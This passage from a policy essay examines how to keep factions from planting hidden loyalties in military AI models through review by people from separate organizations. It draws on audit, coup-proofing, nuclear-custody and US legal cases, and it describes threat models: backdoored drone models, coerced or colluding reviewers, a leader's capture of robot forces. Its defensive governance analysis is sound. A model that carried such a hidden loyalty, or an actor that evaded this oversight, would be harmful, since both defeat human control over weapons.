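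The same office supervised Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, alongside the federal deposit insurer. Congressional investigators largely blamed its 2008 failure on late corrective action, which they traced to inconsistent oversight by the two agencies. Adding a second organization doesn't help much if its objections can go unanswered. A pairing rule has to state in advance that a reviewer's refusal stops the change until someone with the authority to resolve it does so on the record.

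### Two firms signing one audit

France has required joint audits since 1966. Two separate accounting firms examine the same company's books, and both sign the report. Of the civilian systems, this is the closest to a two-person rule with reviewers from different organizations. Investors can be deceived only if both firms are complicit or careless.

Pairing reviewers may make each of them less careful. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) presents a mathematical model in which a joint audit by one big firm and one small firm can produce less precise evidence than an audit by a single firm. Each firm benefits from the other's work, so each is tempted to do less of its own.

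As a hypothetical example, suppose one careful reviewer working alone catches 80 percent of harmful changes and misses 20 percent. Two equally careful reviewers together miss only 4 percent if their mistakes are independent. But if each relaxes and catches only half, together they miss 25 percent, which is worse than one careful reviewer. To do better than that reviewer, each of the two must catch more than about 55 percent. A second reviewer therefore adds protection even if both make somewhat less effort, but not if each relies on the other to catch problems.

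The results from actual audits are mixed. *Mandated joint audits*, a study published in January 2026, found that joint audits cost more and that the higher fees reflected extra work and better quality. One of its measures was auditors' willingness to warn that a company might not survive, which is a reasonable sign of independence because clients dislike such warnings. But large French companies don't have clearly better accounts than large companies elsewhere in Europe. They make about as much use of accounting estimates that managers can adjust to flatter profits, and they may be slightly more likely to report earnings that only just beat a target. This comparison is a weak test of joint audits because countries differ in many other ways.

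Denmark abolished its joint-audit requirement in 2005. One argument for doing so was that managers might play one auditor off against the other, for example by taking a doubtful question to whichever firm seemed more likely to agree. An engineer could do the same with two reviewers. Sending every question and answer to both reviewers would make this harder.

Joint auditors usually change at different times, so that one of them always knows the company. The same arrangement would suit reviewers who serve fixed terms. If each reviewer serves for a year and one of the two is replaced every six months, no pair works together for more than six months, and each newcomer joins someone who already knows the model.

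## Armed forces and nuclear custody: cross-country data and cases

Rulers who fear a coup have tried similar methods on whole armies, splitting their forces between rival organizations and rotating officers often so that no commander builds a personal following. Political scientists call such measures coup-proofing and have compared the results across many countries and decades.

### Rival forces and failed coups

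Counterbalancing is a common form of coup-proofing in which a regime builds armed forces outside the regular military, such as a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia. In *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a 2020 Hamilton College interview, the political scientist Erica De Bruin explains how this is supposed to work. The extra force reports to the regime independently of the military chain of command, and it has access to the places that plotters would have to seize, so it can intercept them.

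De Bruin (2021) points out in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies looked mainly at rulers who had counterbalanced and stayed in power, which makes it hard to know whether counterbalancing kept them there. To find out whether it works, De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. Her data also cover rulers who fell.

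Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found that attempts succeed less often against rulers who counterbalance, but that those rulers don't face fewer of them.

She also studied 16 attempts closely to see what stopped the 12 that failed. She considered two explanations. Plotters might have been unable to coordinate because the leaders of separate forces rarely meet, or soldiers in the separate force might have resisted because a new regime could demote or disband them. She found much more evidence of resistance than of failed coordination.

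If the same holds for reviewers, keeping an army reviewer and a navy reviewer from talking matters less than choosing a reviewer from an organization that would lose something if the faction succeeded. A navy reviewer has a strong reason to refuse a change that would make a shared model favor an army commander, while a reviewer from a small agency that depends on the army for its budget has much less.

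Where the separate force is stationed also seems to matter. Matthews (2025) examined 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters who captured the leader were significantly more likely to succeed, and that independent presidential guards made capture much less likely. Release is the step in a model pipeline that no faction can avoid, so a program with few outside reviewers could assign one there first.

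Counterbalancing also has dangers. De Bruin found that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year, probably because regular soldiers resent it. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her 2020 book, new militias and intelligence services were followed by more attempts, while new presidential guards and militarized police showed no significant link. Individual cases only partly fit this pattern. Ghana's president was overthrown despite creating a presidential guard, as was Mali's president, who had built up a militia. The governments of Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and were not overthrown.

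Rulers who expect a coup have a reason to create a new force, and they were already more likely to face a coup, so resentment may not be the whole explanation. De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule this out with her data. She also found that coup attempts are more likely to grow into civil wars when a rival force exists. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and a second coup in 1965 that became a civil war.

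Researchers disagree about how well coup-proofing works overall. Powell (2017) cites seven studies as evidence that it makes coups less likely. Gutmann, an economist who reviewed De Bruin's book, wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. Researchers may disagree partly because some measure whether coup attempts are prevented and others measure whether attempts are defeated.

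### What constant reshuffling does to an army

The case for moving officers between units is that a commander who stays with one can win its loyalty and turn it against the government. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that regimes that fear a coup accept weaker armies to prevent one. Her main example is South Vietnam, whose president, Ngo Dinh Diem, survived a coup attempt in 1960 and a bombing of his palace in 1962 before a coup succeeded in 1963.

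Diem and a later president, Nguyen Van Thieu, frequently reshuffled their commanders. According to a US Army history that Talmadge quotes, this "prevented commanders from gaining the full support of their troops." The two presidents also gave the airborne troops, marines and rangers separate chains of command, so that they could call on the other forces if one rebelled. These forces then struggled to coordinate in battle.

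South Vietnam's army was weak for other reasons besides the reshuffling of commanders. The country's presidents also promoted officers for loyalty and removed capable ones who might become rivals. In the first half of 1969, 66 percent of the army's maneuver battalions did no training. These problems would probably have made the army fight badly even if every commander had stayed in post for years.

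The exception was the 1st Division, stationed near the North Vietnamese border and too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup. Thieu gave it to Ngo Quang Truong, a skilled tactician with no interest in politics, who chose battalion commanders for their ability and trained the division regularly. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, judged its performance virtually indistinguishable from that of North Vietnamese units. This is good evidence for merit promotion and regular training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving commanders in place.

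*The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) describes how Iraq's army fought better late in the Iran–Iraq War, after Saddam Hussein changed how it handled promotions, training, command and information. The army became ineffective again when the war ended. Several policies changed together both times, so in this case, too, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one.

*Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (Narang and Talmadge, 2018) found that states engaged in coup-proofing were substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even after controlling for wealth, other material resources and regime type. Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* reports that, in the same study, militaries that excluded officers for reasons other than merit, such as ethnicity or ideology, were about three times as likely to lose, while the presence of paramilitary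 forces or heavily armed police had no significant effect.

These results favor requiring reviewers to come from separate organizations over screening them for loyalty, which would also shrink the pool of experts. But they are weak evidence that adding a second organization does no harm, because there have been too few wars to detect a moderate effect.

In a professional army, moving leaders may do less harm than the South Vietnamese case suggests. In 2003 the US Army began keeping soldiers together for longer, expecting stable units to perform better. *The Effect of Personnel Stability on Organizational Performance* (2008), a RAND doctoral dissertation, tested this with battalions at the Army's National Training Center. It found no strong relationship between stable battalion leadership and proficiency in training.

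An outside organization can also do harm in how it uses its power. Lyall and Zhukov (2023) studied 1,048 Soviet rifle divisions in the Second World War, some of which faced more violent coercion from their own side than others. They argue that coercion reduced desertion but increased deaths and injuries, and made committed soldiers show less initiative. An outside review office that punished engineers for every change it refused would be a far milder threat, but it could likewise make them more obedient and less willing to take initiative.

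### From armies to two reviewers

None of these studies estimates the probability that two reviewers will collude. De Bruin compared countries, and a coup involves hundreds or thousands of armed people, so soldiers in a rival force can see it happening. A navy reviewer with every reason to resist a secret loyalty may still not notice one hidden in a change. The coup data support choosing reviewers with a reason to object, but those reviewers also need the time and skill to find the problem.

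De Bruin's book also covers only traditional military coups, not cases in which a sitting leader illegally takes more power. A presidential guard and an army both answer to the ruler, so the guard is a poor defense against the ruler. Her findings therefore don't show that pairing reviewers from separate organizations would protect against a faction led by the official who controls both organizations.

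The drawbacks of rotating military commanders also apply poorly to reviewers. A battalion commander has to earn the trust of several hundred soldiers, while a reviewer mainly needs to understand the model and would lose some of that knowledge by moving often. Rotation could also make decisions inconsistent. Modern War Institute's *After 9/11, the United States Didn’t Fight a Twenty-Year War* describes how US units in Iraq and Afghanistan swung between combat and winning over local people as commanders with different beliefs succeeded each other. Written standards for approving changes would reduce this problem among reviewers.

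The coup data may be most useful as a warning about resentment. Engineers who resent an outside reviewer are unlikely to revolt, but they could stop explaining their changes or find ways around the review. An organization they already work with might meet less resistance than a new oversight body, though this is a guess based on a very different setting.

### Conspiracies and coercion

Nuclear facilities have had insider conspiracies too, although security experts tend to discount them. Bunn and Sagan report that in 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. A rule that any two authorized employees must act together gives little protection if both can come from the same group of conspirators.

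People assigned to check others' work can also join a conspiracy. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. Adding reviewers from the same office may therefore add potential conspirators. Bunn and Sagan recommend "red teams", groups that look for ways several insiders could defeat a system together. For a model pipeline, a red team could use two real reviewer accounts to try to get a harmless but forbidden change into a test version of the model.

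Coercion defeated the two-person rule at the Northern Bank in 2004, and it had worked before. *The Other Insiders* (Applegate, 2014) describes the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery at Heathrow Airport. The outer doors needed two keys and the inner doors two combinations, so the robbers coerced two guards and left with gold worth £26 million.

Applegate, an Air Force cadet working at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, suggested that two-person control might make coercion easier, because someone who holds only half of a code may see less reason to risk their life for it. This was an untested hypothesis for a planned survey, and the effect would have to be large to make coercion easier overall. If a lone keyholder would give in to a threat half the time, two keyholders who decide independently would be easier to coerce only if each gave in more than 71 percent of the time.

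A lottery would help much more against this threat than against a faction. The Northern Bank robbers knew whose families to take hostage. If a program draws two reviewers from a pool of 40 and keeps their names secret until they have decided, a gang that has coerced two people in advance has one chance in 780 of having the right pair. It would need to coerce 29 people for a better than even chance. If the names leak on the day of the draw and the review takes a week, the gang has that week to find the reviewers.

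### Cheating among missile officers

Reviewers can share a bad habit without having a common goal. In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on monthly proficiency tests, and that some had texted answers to others. Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into drug offenses. The Air Force eventually implicated about 90 of the roughly 190 launch officers at the base, either for cheating or for knowing about it and staying silent.

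These officers worked in pairs under a two-person rule. They had passed demanding background checks, and there was no sign that they wanted to misuse a weapon. They were under career pressure because commanders used test scores in deciding promotions. The pass mark was 90 percent, but many officers felt they needed 100. The Air Force removed nine commanders and made the tests pass–fail.

If 90 of 190 reviewers tolerated a shortcut, a random draw of two reviewers would pick two who tolerated it 22 percent of the time. Rotating reviewers within the base would only bring those who tolerated it into contact with each other. A reviewer from another organization might not share the habit, but changing the incentive that produced it would be a more direct remedy. Copying test answers is very different from approving sabotage, so the case is better evidence about careless approvals than about political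 factions.

### A warning lost in a transfer

Rotation and separation can both make a dangerous insider harder to spot. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas. Bunn and Sagan write that he had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues for years. His previous hospital kept detailed notes on its staff, but the Army destroyed such local files when people moved, and the evaluations it passed on were all positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, and his colleagues knew he was about to transfer.

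An FBI-led task force had also seen emails between Hasan and a suspected terrorist. Its San Diego office and its Washington office each thought the other was monitoring further messages, and neither was.

A program that rotates its reviewers therefore needs a permanent record of concerns about them that goes with them to the next post. When reviewers come from two organizations, one named office should be responsible for acting on warnings from both. Such warnings may be fairly common. In one study of insiders who had sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, 97 percent had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand.

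### New leaders for China's Rocket Force

China's Rocket Force controls the country's land-based nuclear missiles. Like other large Chinese military units, it has a commander and a political commissar, who represents the Communist Party and shares responsibility for running the unit. On 31 July 2023 China replaced both at once. The new commander, Wang Houbin, came from the navy, and the new commissar, Xu Xisheng, from the air force.

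The government gave no reason at the time. Many analysts inferred that Xi Jinping, who heads both the party and the military, no longer trusted the force's own senior officers. Later announcements partly support this. In 2024 the party confirmed that it had expelled the previous commander, Li Yuchao, for serious violations of discipline and law. Other former Rocket Force leaders also lost their posts or party membership, and the most commonly reported explanation is corruption in buying equipment. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can be sure whether disloyalty also played a part.

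The trouble continued under the outsiders. In October 2025 the defense ministry announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including Wang Houbin, for serious breaches of discipline and suspected crimes involving very large sums. The purge had spread far beyond the missile service, since the nine also included a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

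If the charges are true, appointing an officer from another service does not guarantee honesty, particularly when corruption is widespread across the armed forces. If they were a pretext, the case shows how much power a common superior has over two supposedly separate leaders, since Xi could appoint and remove both. Neither reading supports relying solely on officers from other services. Bringing in outsiders may still have broken up local arrangements within the Rocket Force, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

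### Who holds the warheads

Several nuclear powers try to prevent the units that would fire a weapon from having sole control of it. In Russia, a separate part of the defense ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, looks after nuclear warheads, including those stored at missile, navy and air force bases. Moon's *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability* gives an unusually detailed account of how the directorate worked. Moon managed a US program that helped Russia secure its warheads until 2013.

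American rules required two people for sensitive work on a warhead. Russian rules required three, one of them a supervisor who watched the other two. The supervisor makes it harder for the other two to collude, but a disloyal supervisor could use their authority to pressure both. An independent observer would avoid that problem.

The directorate also kept whole groups of guards apart. Warheads changed hands between train crews and site guards at rail transfer points. Both groups had the same clearances and access to warheads, but the Russians insisted on bulletproof glass between the two groups inside the operations center, even while they exchanged custody documents. They told the Americans that the glass was there to prevent collusion. The American system did not separate groups within a site to that extent.

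The US military regularly moves people to new posts, whereas the Russian directorate discouraged moves. Its officers generally spent most of their careers at one remote base, where their families lived close together and would quickly notice odd behavior. Long acquaintance makes it easier to trade favors, as the theory of repeated deals predicts, but it can also make a change in someone's behavior easier to see. Moon gives no figures on which approach prevented more thefts. The glass may have been a way to keep the advantages of a settled community while limiting opportunities for collusion, though that is an inference.

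A stable, well-vetted workforce can also come under pressure all at once. Russian television later reported that officers at the directorate's facilities earned no more than $70 a month in the mid-1990s, and US officials worried that outsiders could exploit this. Pairing people from different units doesn't help much if all of them need money. Entry to the directorate also depended heavily on its chief, General Igor Valynkin, who was said to interview every candidate personally. Careful selection probably improved the workforce, but a faction that controlled such an office could choose everyone in the pool of potential reviewers.

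In January 2001, two members of a Russian delegation visiting the US Navy base at Kings Bay, Georgia, swapped identity badges, and the contractor checking the badges let both through. Random assignment of reviewers has the same weakness if one person can approve a change with another's password or access card. The system therefore has to confirm that each approval came from the reviewer it chose.

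France divides nuclear custody by giving a role to the gendarmerie, a police force with military status. Since 1964, a special branch of the gendarmerie has guarded nuclear weapons and helped the government keep control of them. This branch answers to the defense minister, not to the air force and navy commanders whose units would deliver the weapons. The separate chain of command is public, but there is little public information about how gendarmes and military crews share access in practice. Both chains of command lead to the minister, so the arrangement protects much better against a disloyal air base than against a disloyal ministry.

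India is usually described as going further, by dividing each weapon's parts among separate organizations. In 2003 the government announced that only a political council chaired by the prime minister could authorize a nuclear strike. It has not published its custody arrangements, but outside analysts have long inferred that civilian nuclear scientists held the fissile cores, the defense research agency held other warhead components, and the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft. Under that arrangement, no organization could have assembled and fired a weapon alone.

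A model is harder to divide in this way. Once someone has copied its weights, the copy works without help from the people who held the original. A custodian can also do much of the job by checking whether an order is genuine, while a reviewer has to judge whether a change is harmful. The closest equivalent would be for one organization to hold the digital key that authorizes a release and another to control the computers that run the model. Those computers would reject any version not signed with the key.

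India's separation seems to be weakening as its forces become readier to fire. A submarine on patrol can't wait for scientists to bring a warhead core, and some newer missiles travel in sealed canisters, so crews probably have to fit the warhead in advance. Commanders of a military AI program could create the same pressure by asking the second organization to approve updates early so that they can be stored for emergencies. That organization would then give up its control long before anyone used the updates.

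## When agencies and branches of government count as separate

Two reviewers from different organizations may still answer to the same person, as French gendarmes and air crews both answer to the defense minister. How well such a pair resists a faction depends on how high up that person is.

### A test for separateness

The pair's common superior is the lowest-ranking official with power over both reviewers, whether through orders, promotion, pay or dismissal. A faction that includes this official or one of their superiors can pressure both reviewers or replace them, while any other faction has to win over each reviewer separately.

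Different people often hold the four powers. An army officer and a navy officer get their promotions through their own services, but the director of a joint AI office can give orders to both if they work there. Two engineers from rival contractors have a common superior if one official can cancel either company's contract.

Suppose an American army reviewer has six people above them: the head of the unit, the director of the army's AI program, the army chief of staff, the army secretary, the defense secretary and the president. Suppose also that each independently has a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) of belonging to a faction.

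| Pair | Lowest common superior | Officials above both | Chance that at least one is in the faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two army officers in one unit | Head of the unit | 6 | 5.9% |
| An army officer and a navy officer | Defense secretary | 2 | 2.0% |
| An army officer and a civilian agency's official | President | 1 | 1.0% |
| An army officer and a federal judge | None | 0 | 0% |
| An army officer and a member of Congress | None | 0 | 0% |

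These figures leave out factions that form among the reviewers. They also treat all officials as equally likely to be disloyal, although a president would have far more to gain from a secretly loyal model than the head of a unit. The last two rows are also slightly optimistic. A president can't dismiss judges or cut their pay, but can appoint judges who share the president's views, and members of Congress often follow a president of their own party.

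An army chief of staff who wants a harmful change approved can pressure the army reviewer but has no authority over the navy one. The defense secretary can quickly reassign both, so pairing reviewers from different services would not stop a secretary who wanted the change approved. The Trump administration used this kind of authority across services on 21 February 2025, when it announced that it was replacing the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the navy and the top lawyers of the army and the air force.

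Reviewers can refuse an improper order. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites South Korean commanders who refused orders during the country's 2024 constitutional crisis. But a superior who plans ahead can instead appoint agreeable reviewers a few months earlier, which is usually legal and attracts much less attention.

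### Agencies under one president

For most of the past century, Congress could make an agency partly independent of the president by limiting the grounds for dismissing its leaders. The best-known example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935.

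In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these faults, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled what was left of the 1935 decision. The majority held that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to one president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the heads of executive agencies. The opinion quotes James Madison, who argued in 1789 that officials of every grade should form a "chain of dependence" leading up to the president. Under the test, the president is now the common superior of almost every agency head.

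The president can probably also remove the members of dozens of similar commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for Congress. The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the central bank, which the Court set apart because of its distinct history. On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to leave in place an injunction that stops Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continues, according to Ballotpedia. A new board to review military AI would have no comparable history, and approving changes to a weapon's software seems even more clearly an executive function than regulating businesses.

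Two executive agencies therefore still count as separate against a faction inside either of them, even if a department head leads it, but not against a faction led by the president. This limit already applied to ordinary departments such as Defense and Energy, whose heads the president could always dismiss. Congress can no longer get around it by giving the second approval to a commission whose members have protected terms.

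*Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress may restrict the removal of lower-ranking officials, as most reviewers would be. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, a district court ruling from October, Furman (2026) held that it still may. Maurene Comey had been a federal prosecutor for nearly ten years when she was dismissed by email in July 2025. She alleged that the reason was her father, a former FBI director and longtime opponent of Trump. Furman ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded her back pay.

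Higher courts may disagree, although in December another judge let a similar lawsuit by a fired immigration judge proceed, as Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*. Even if higher courts uphold the protection, it works slowly. Comey won 15 months after the email, and by the time a military reviewer won that late, a replacement would long since have approved the change.

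### The dismissal of the inspectors general

Inspectors general audit US federal departments from the inside and investigate misconduct. Their offices might be a good source of second reviewers, because they already know the department and report to Congress as well as to its head. For decades before 2025, inspectors general stayed in their posts when the presidency changed hands, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

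On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. A president had to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification for each removal, as Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch* explains, but Trump gave neither. The departments then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history of *Storch v. Hegseth*.

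Eight of the inspectors sued, including the one responsible for the Defense Department. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. One reason, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025), was that he could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. In July 2026, after the *Slaughter* decision, Reyes told both sides to prepare to argue the remaining claims. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, counts at least four more dismissals since the first 17.

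A department that controls a reviewer's login can immediately stop that person from reviewing, even if the law protects them from dismissal. The second organization should therefore issue its own reviewers' accounts and signing keys. The department could still lock those reviewers out of the building, but it couldn't approve a change in their place.

It also matters who can replace a fired inspector general. Lawfare (2025), a legal-affairs site, argued soon after the dismissals that the notice rule was probably unconstitutional, and that the law constrained the president mainly by limiting who could serve as a replacement. Trump later replaced the acting heads of three of the offices, which the law allows if the replacement already works for an inspector general. The president still chooses the replacement, but from a smaller pool. Choosing at random from that pool would limit the president's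 influence further, at least for reviewers below the rank of agency head.

Changes to the model should stop until someone fills the vacant seat. Vacancies on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines US counterterrorism programs, don't stop those programs. Trump removed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member on a board that needs three to act. The programs continued because they had never needed the board's approval. If the board had been required to approve new programs, removing its members would have frozen those programs.

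The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use this effect deliberately, by stopping commissions from acting when too few members are present or by requiring more than a bare majority. A president who fired the other party's members would then gain nothing until the Senate confirmed replacements. Such rules also make deadlock more likely.

### Congress as the second approver

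If every executive reviewer answers to the president, taking the second reviewer from Congress would avoid a common superior, but three Supreme Court decisions rule out the simplest ways of doing this.

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a law that let the attorney general suspend a deportation but allowed either house of Congress to reverse the decision. The House of Representatives reversed the suspension of Jagdish Rai Chadha's deportation. The Supreme Court held that an act of Congress changing someone's legal rights is lawmaking, so both houses must pass it and the president must have the chance to veto it. A law that let a House committee veto changes to a military model would very likely be unconstitutional for the same reason.

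*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) blocked a less direct route. A deficit-reduction law had told the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to calculate spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. The president appoints the comptroller general, but only Congress can remove one. The Court's reasoning was similar to the separateness test. It said that officials obey whoever can remove them, so the comptroller general was Congress's agent, and Congress's agents can't exercise executive power. Justice Byron White objected that Congress had never removed a comptroller general and would need a resolution the president could veto to do so. He was probably right that the comptroller general had little reason to fear removal, but the majority's rule is still the law.

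In the airports case, *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), Congress had handed Washington's two federal airports to a regional authority on condition that nine members of Congress sit on a board with a veto over major decisions. Officially they sat as individuals representing airport users, but the Court ruled that this made no difference. If the veto was an executive power, members of Congress couldn't hold it, and if it was a legislative power, both houses and the president had to take part. A program therefore couldn't solve the problem by inviting two senators onto a review board as private experts.

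Congress can still require its own approval if the approval takes the form of a law. A statute could bar any new class of military model from service until both houses pass a resolution approving it and the president signs the resolution. If Congress does nothing, the model stays out of service, just as it would if a reviewer refused to sign. Congress could include these approvals in the defense authorization act it passes every year, but it couldn't deal with hundreds of small changes.

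Congressional committees also have informal power. The Defense Department has long sought their agreement before moving large sums between programs, because the same committees help decide its next budget. This informal veto lasts only as long as the department's leaders care about the committees' goodwill. In March 2019, the department moved $1 billion towards a border wall even though House committees objected.

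Under *Slaughter*, Congress can still create bodies that assist with its own work, such as gathering information. GAO analysts could examine a military model and report their findings. This could embarrass a department into withdrawing the model, but the analysts couldn't block its release. Forethought recommends expanding GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security.

### Approval and notification

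A change that needs approval cannot go ahead until the second party agrees, whereas one that needs only notification goes ahead once the first party has told the second, unless someone stops it. If the second party is busy, frightened or missing, the old model stays in service under an approval rule but is replaced by the new one under a notification rule.

The American president has to tell Congress about large arms sales in advance, and Congress can stop one only by passing a resolution that the president may veto. In 2019 Congress passed three such resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. Since an override takes two-thirds of both chambers, a president needs the support of only a little over a third of one chamber to go ahead with a sale.

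Several current proposals for overseeing government AI also rely on notification. Forethought proposes that agencies log their use of AI comprehensively and that software automatically flag suspicious behavior to a court or a congressional committee. This would make a secret loyalty riskier to use but would not keep one out of a model, and the model might have been in service for months by the time a committee held a hearing.

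Some surveillance in the United States already requires approval from two branches of government. Since 1978, officials who want to wiretap a suspected foreign agent inside the country have generally needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The chief justice chooses the court's 11 judges from the federal district courts for terms of up to seven years. The attorney general or a senior deputy must approve each application before a judge sees it, so this is in effect a two-person rule whose approvers have no common superior. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance immediately but must apply to the court within seven days.

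The court rejected only 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. This suggests little scrutiny, though it may also mean that officials rarely file weak applications. The court reported that about a quarter of the applications in one three-month period of 2013 changed substantially during its review.

A more serious weakness is that the judges usually hear only the government's side. In 2016 and 2017, four different judges approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, and an FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email that colleagues relied on for one of them. The judges depended on the FBI for facts, even though it had no control over their pay or promotion. A judge reviewing a model would depend even more on the engineers' account,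 unless the court had technical staff who could test the model.

The Supreme Court has also said that Congress generally may not give federal judges administrative duties unrelated to judging, though judges have always issued warrants. It would therefore probably be easier for a court to approve a change to whose messages an intelligence model searches, much like a warrant, than a change to how a drone navigates.

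In Germany the second approver is the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's consent, normally in advance, for armed operations abroad. Under a 2005 law, the government's request must state the mission, the area, the maximum number of troops and the duration. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't rewrite it, and it can withdraw its consent later. Small deployments go ahead unless enough members ask for a full debate within seven days. If danger is imminent, the government can act first and seek consent afterwards. If the operation is over before the Bundestag can vote, as a 2011 evacuation from Libya was, the government only has to report on it.

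The Bundestag is less separate from the government than a judge would be, because a chancellor normally leads a majority there. In 2001 Gerhard Schröder combined the vote on sending troops to join the American campaign against terrorism with a vote of confidence in his government. Members of his coalition who opposed the deployment could defeat it only by bringing him down, and he won with two votes more than he needed. In parliamentary systems, people in both branches may answer to the same party leaders.

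Still, the German law shows how an outside body can approve something well defined without running it. A court or parliamentary committee could approve a model's purpose, grading instructions and first release, and leave routine updates to two executive reviewers. A committee would have to give these approvals in secret for most military models, without the public debate that gives the Bundestag's vote much of its force.

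### Reviewers from opposing parties

American election offices often pair people who want opposite outcomes. Each county election board in Ohio has two Democrats and two Republicans, and staff keep ballots behind two locks, with each party holding the key to one. In several other states, two-party teams collect ballots from drop boxes. The arrangement works even if both officials are partisan, because each would lose if the other cheated.

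Pairing protects only what the two people control. In Mesa County, Colorado, two-party teams handled the ballots, but the elected clerk, Tina Peters, ran the election office and could still give someone access to the voting machines. In 2021 she arranged for an outsider to attend an update of the machines' software under another man's name, and he copied their hard drives. A jury convicted her in 2024.

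The US armed forces would struggle to copy this practice of pairing reviewers by party. Their rules bar active-duty members from most partisan activity, and personnel files don't record party membership, so a program would have to ask officers to declare a party and use the answer to assign work. Politicians would soon have a reason to ask about the party balance of other posts, and officers might begin to see each other as partisans. Federal law already forbids managers to base personnel decisions about civilian staff on political affiliation.

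Political party may also be the wrong way to divide reviewers, because a faction loyal to one commander could include supporters of both parties. Religion was a similarly poor guide to who had plotted against Indira Gandhi. A program could instead pair reviewers with opposing interests, like the interests that led rival forces to resist coups in De Bruin's cases. If the air force built a shared targeting model, the second reviewer could come from the army units whose positions the model has to recognize as friendly.

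### The case for undivided command

People who want checks between branches worry most about capture by the head of the executive. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a scenario in which a head of state insists that the robots replacing human soldiers must obey the commander-in-chief. Under pressure to deploy quickly, developers train the robots to follow both the law and the leader, without deciding which takes priority. Any reviewer in the executive branch who objected would be opposing their own superior. The report therefore recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that no one person could remove others, including government oversight.

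Alexander Hamilton made the opposing case in 1788, writing that directing a war, more than any other task of government, calls for one person in charge. The majority in *Slaughter* relied on his broader argument that dividing executive power makes government slower and less able to keep secrets, and lets officials conceal their mistakes by blaming one another. In military AI, if a court and a defense ministry both approved a model that then attacked the wrong people, each could blame the other. The majority also pointed out that most early state governors could act only with a council's consent, an arrangement the framers had seen fail. The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the framers' views varied more than the majority allowed.

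Much depends on whether approving a change to a model is an act of command. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, but it gives Congress the power to raise and fund the armed forces and to make rules for them. Choosing a target is plainly an act of command, but requiring that no drone model contain a hidden exemption for certain vehicles seems much closer to making rules. Building a model also takes long enough that a few days of outside review would rarely affect a battle. The argument for putting one person in charge is much stronger when a deployed model is failing in combat and needs urgent repair. Even Forethought accepts that safeguards can slow adoption and that a democracy has to survive foreign competition, so it prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

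The emergency rules for German deployments and American wiretaps suggest a compromise. Two executive reviewers could approve an urgent repair at once, but the computers running the model would return to the previous version after seven days unless the outside approver agreed. A faction could still do serious harm in a week, and it would have good reason to call its changes urgent. The emergency route should therefore cover only narrow repairs, not new training data or grading instructions, which are the most likely places to plant a secret loyalty and seldom need to change overnight.

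## Separate reviewers in AI model pipelines today

### Two approvals at AI developers

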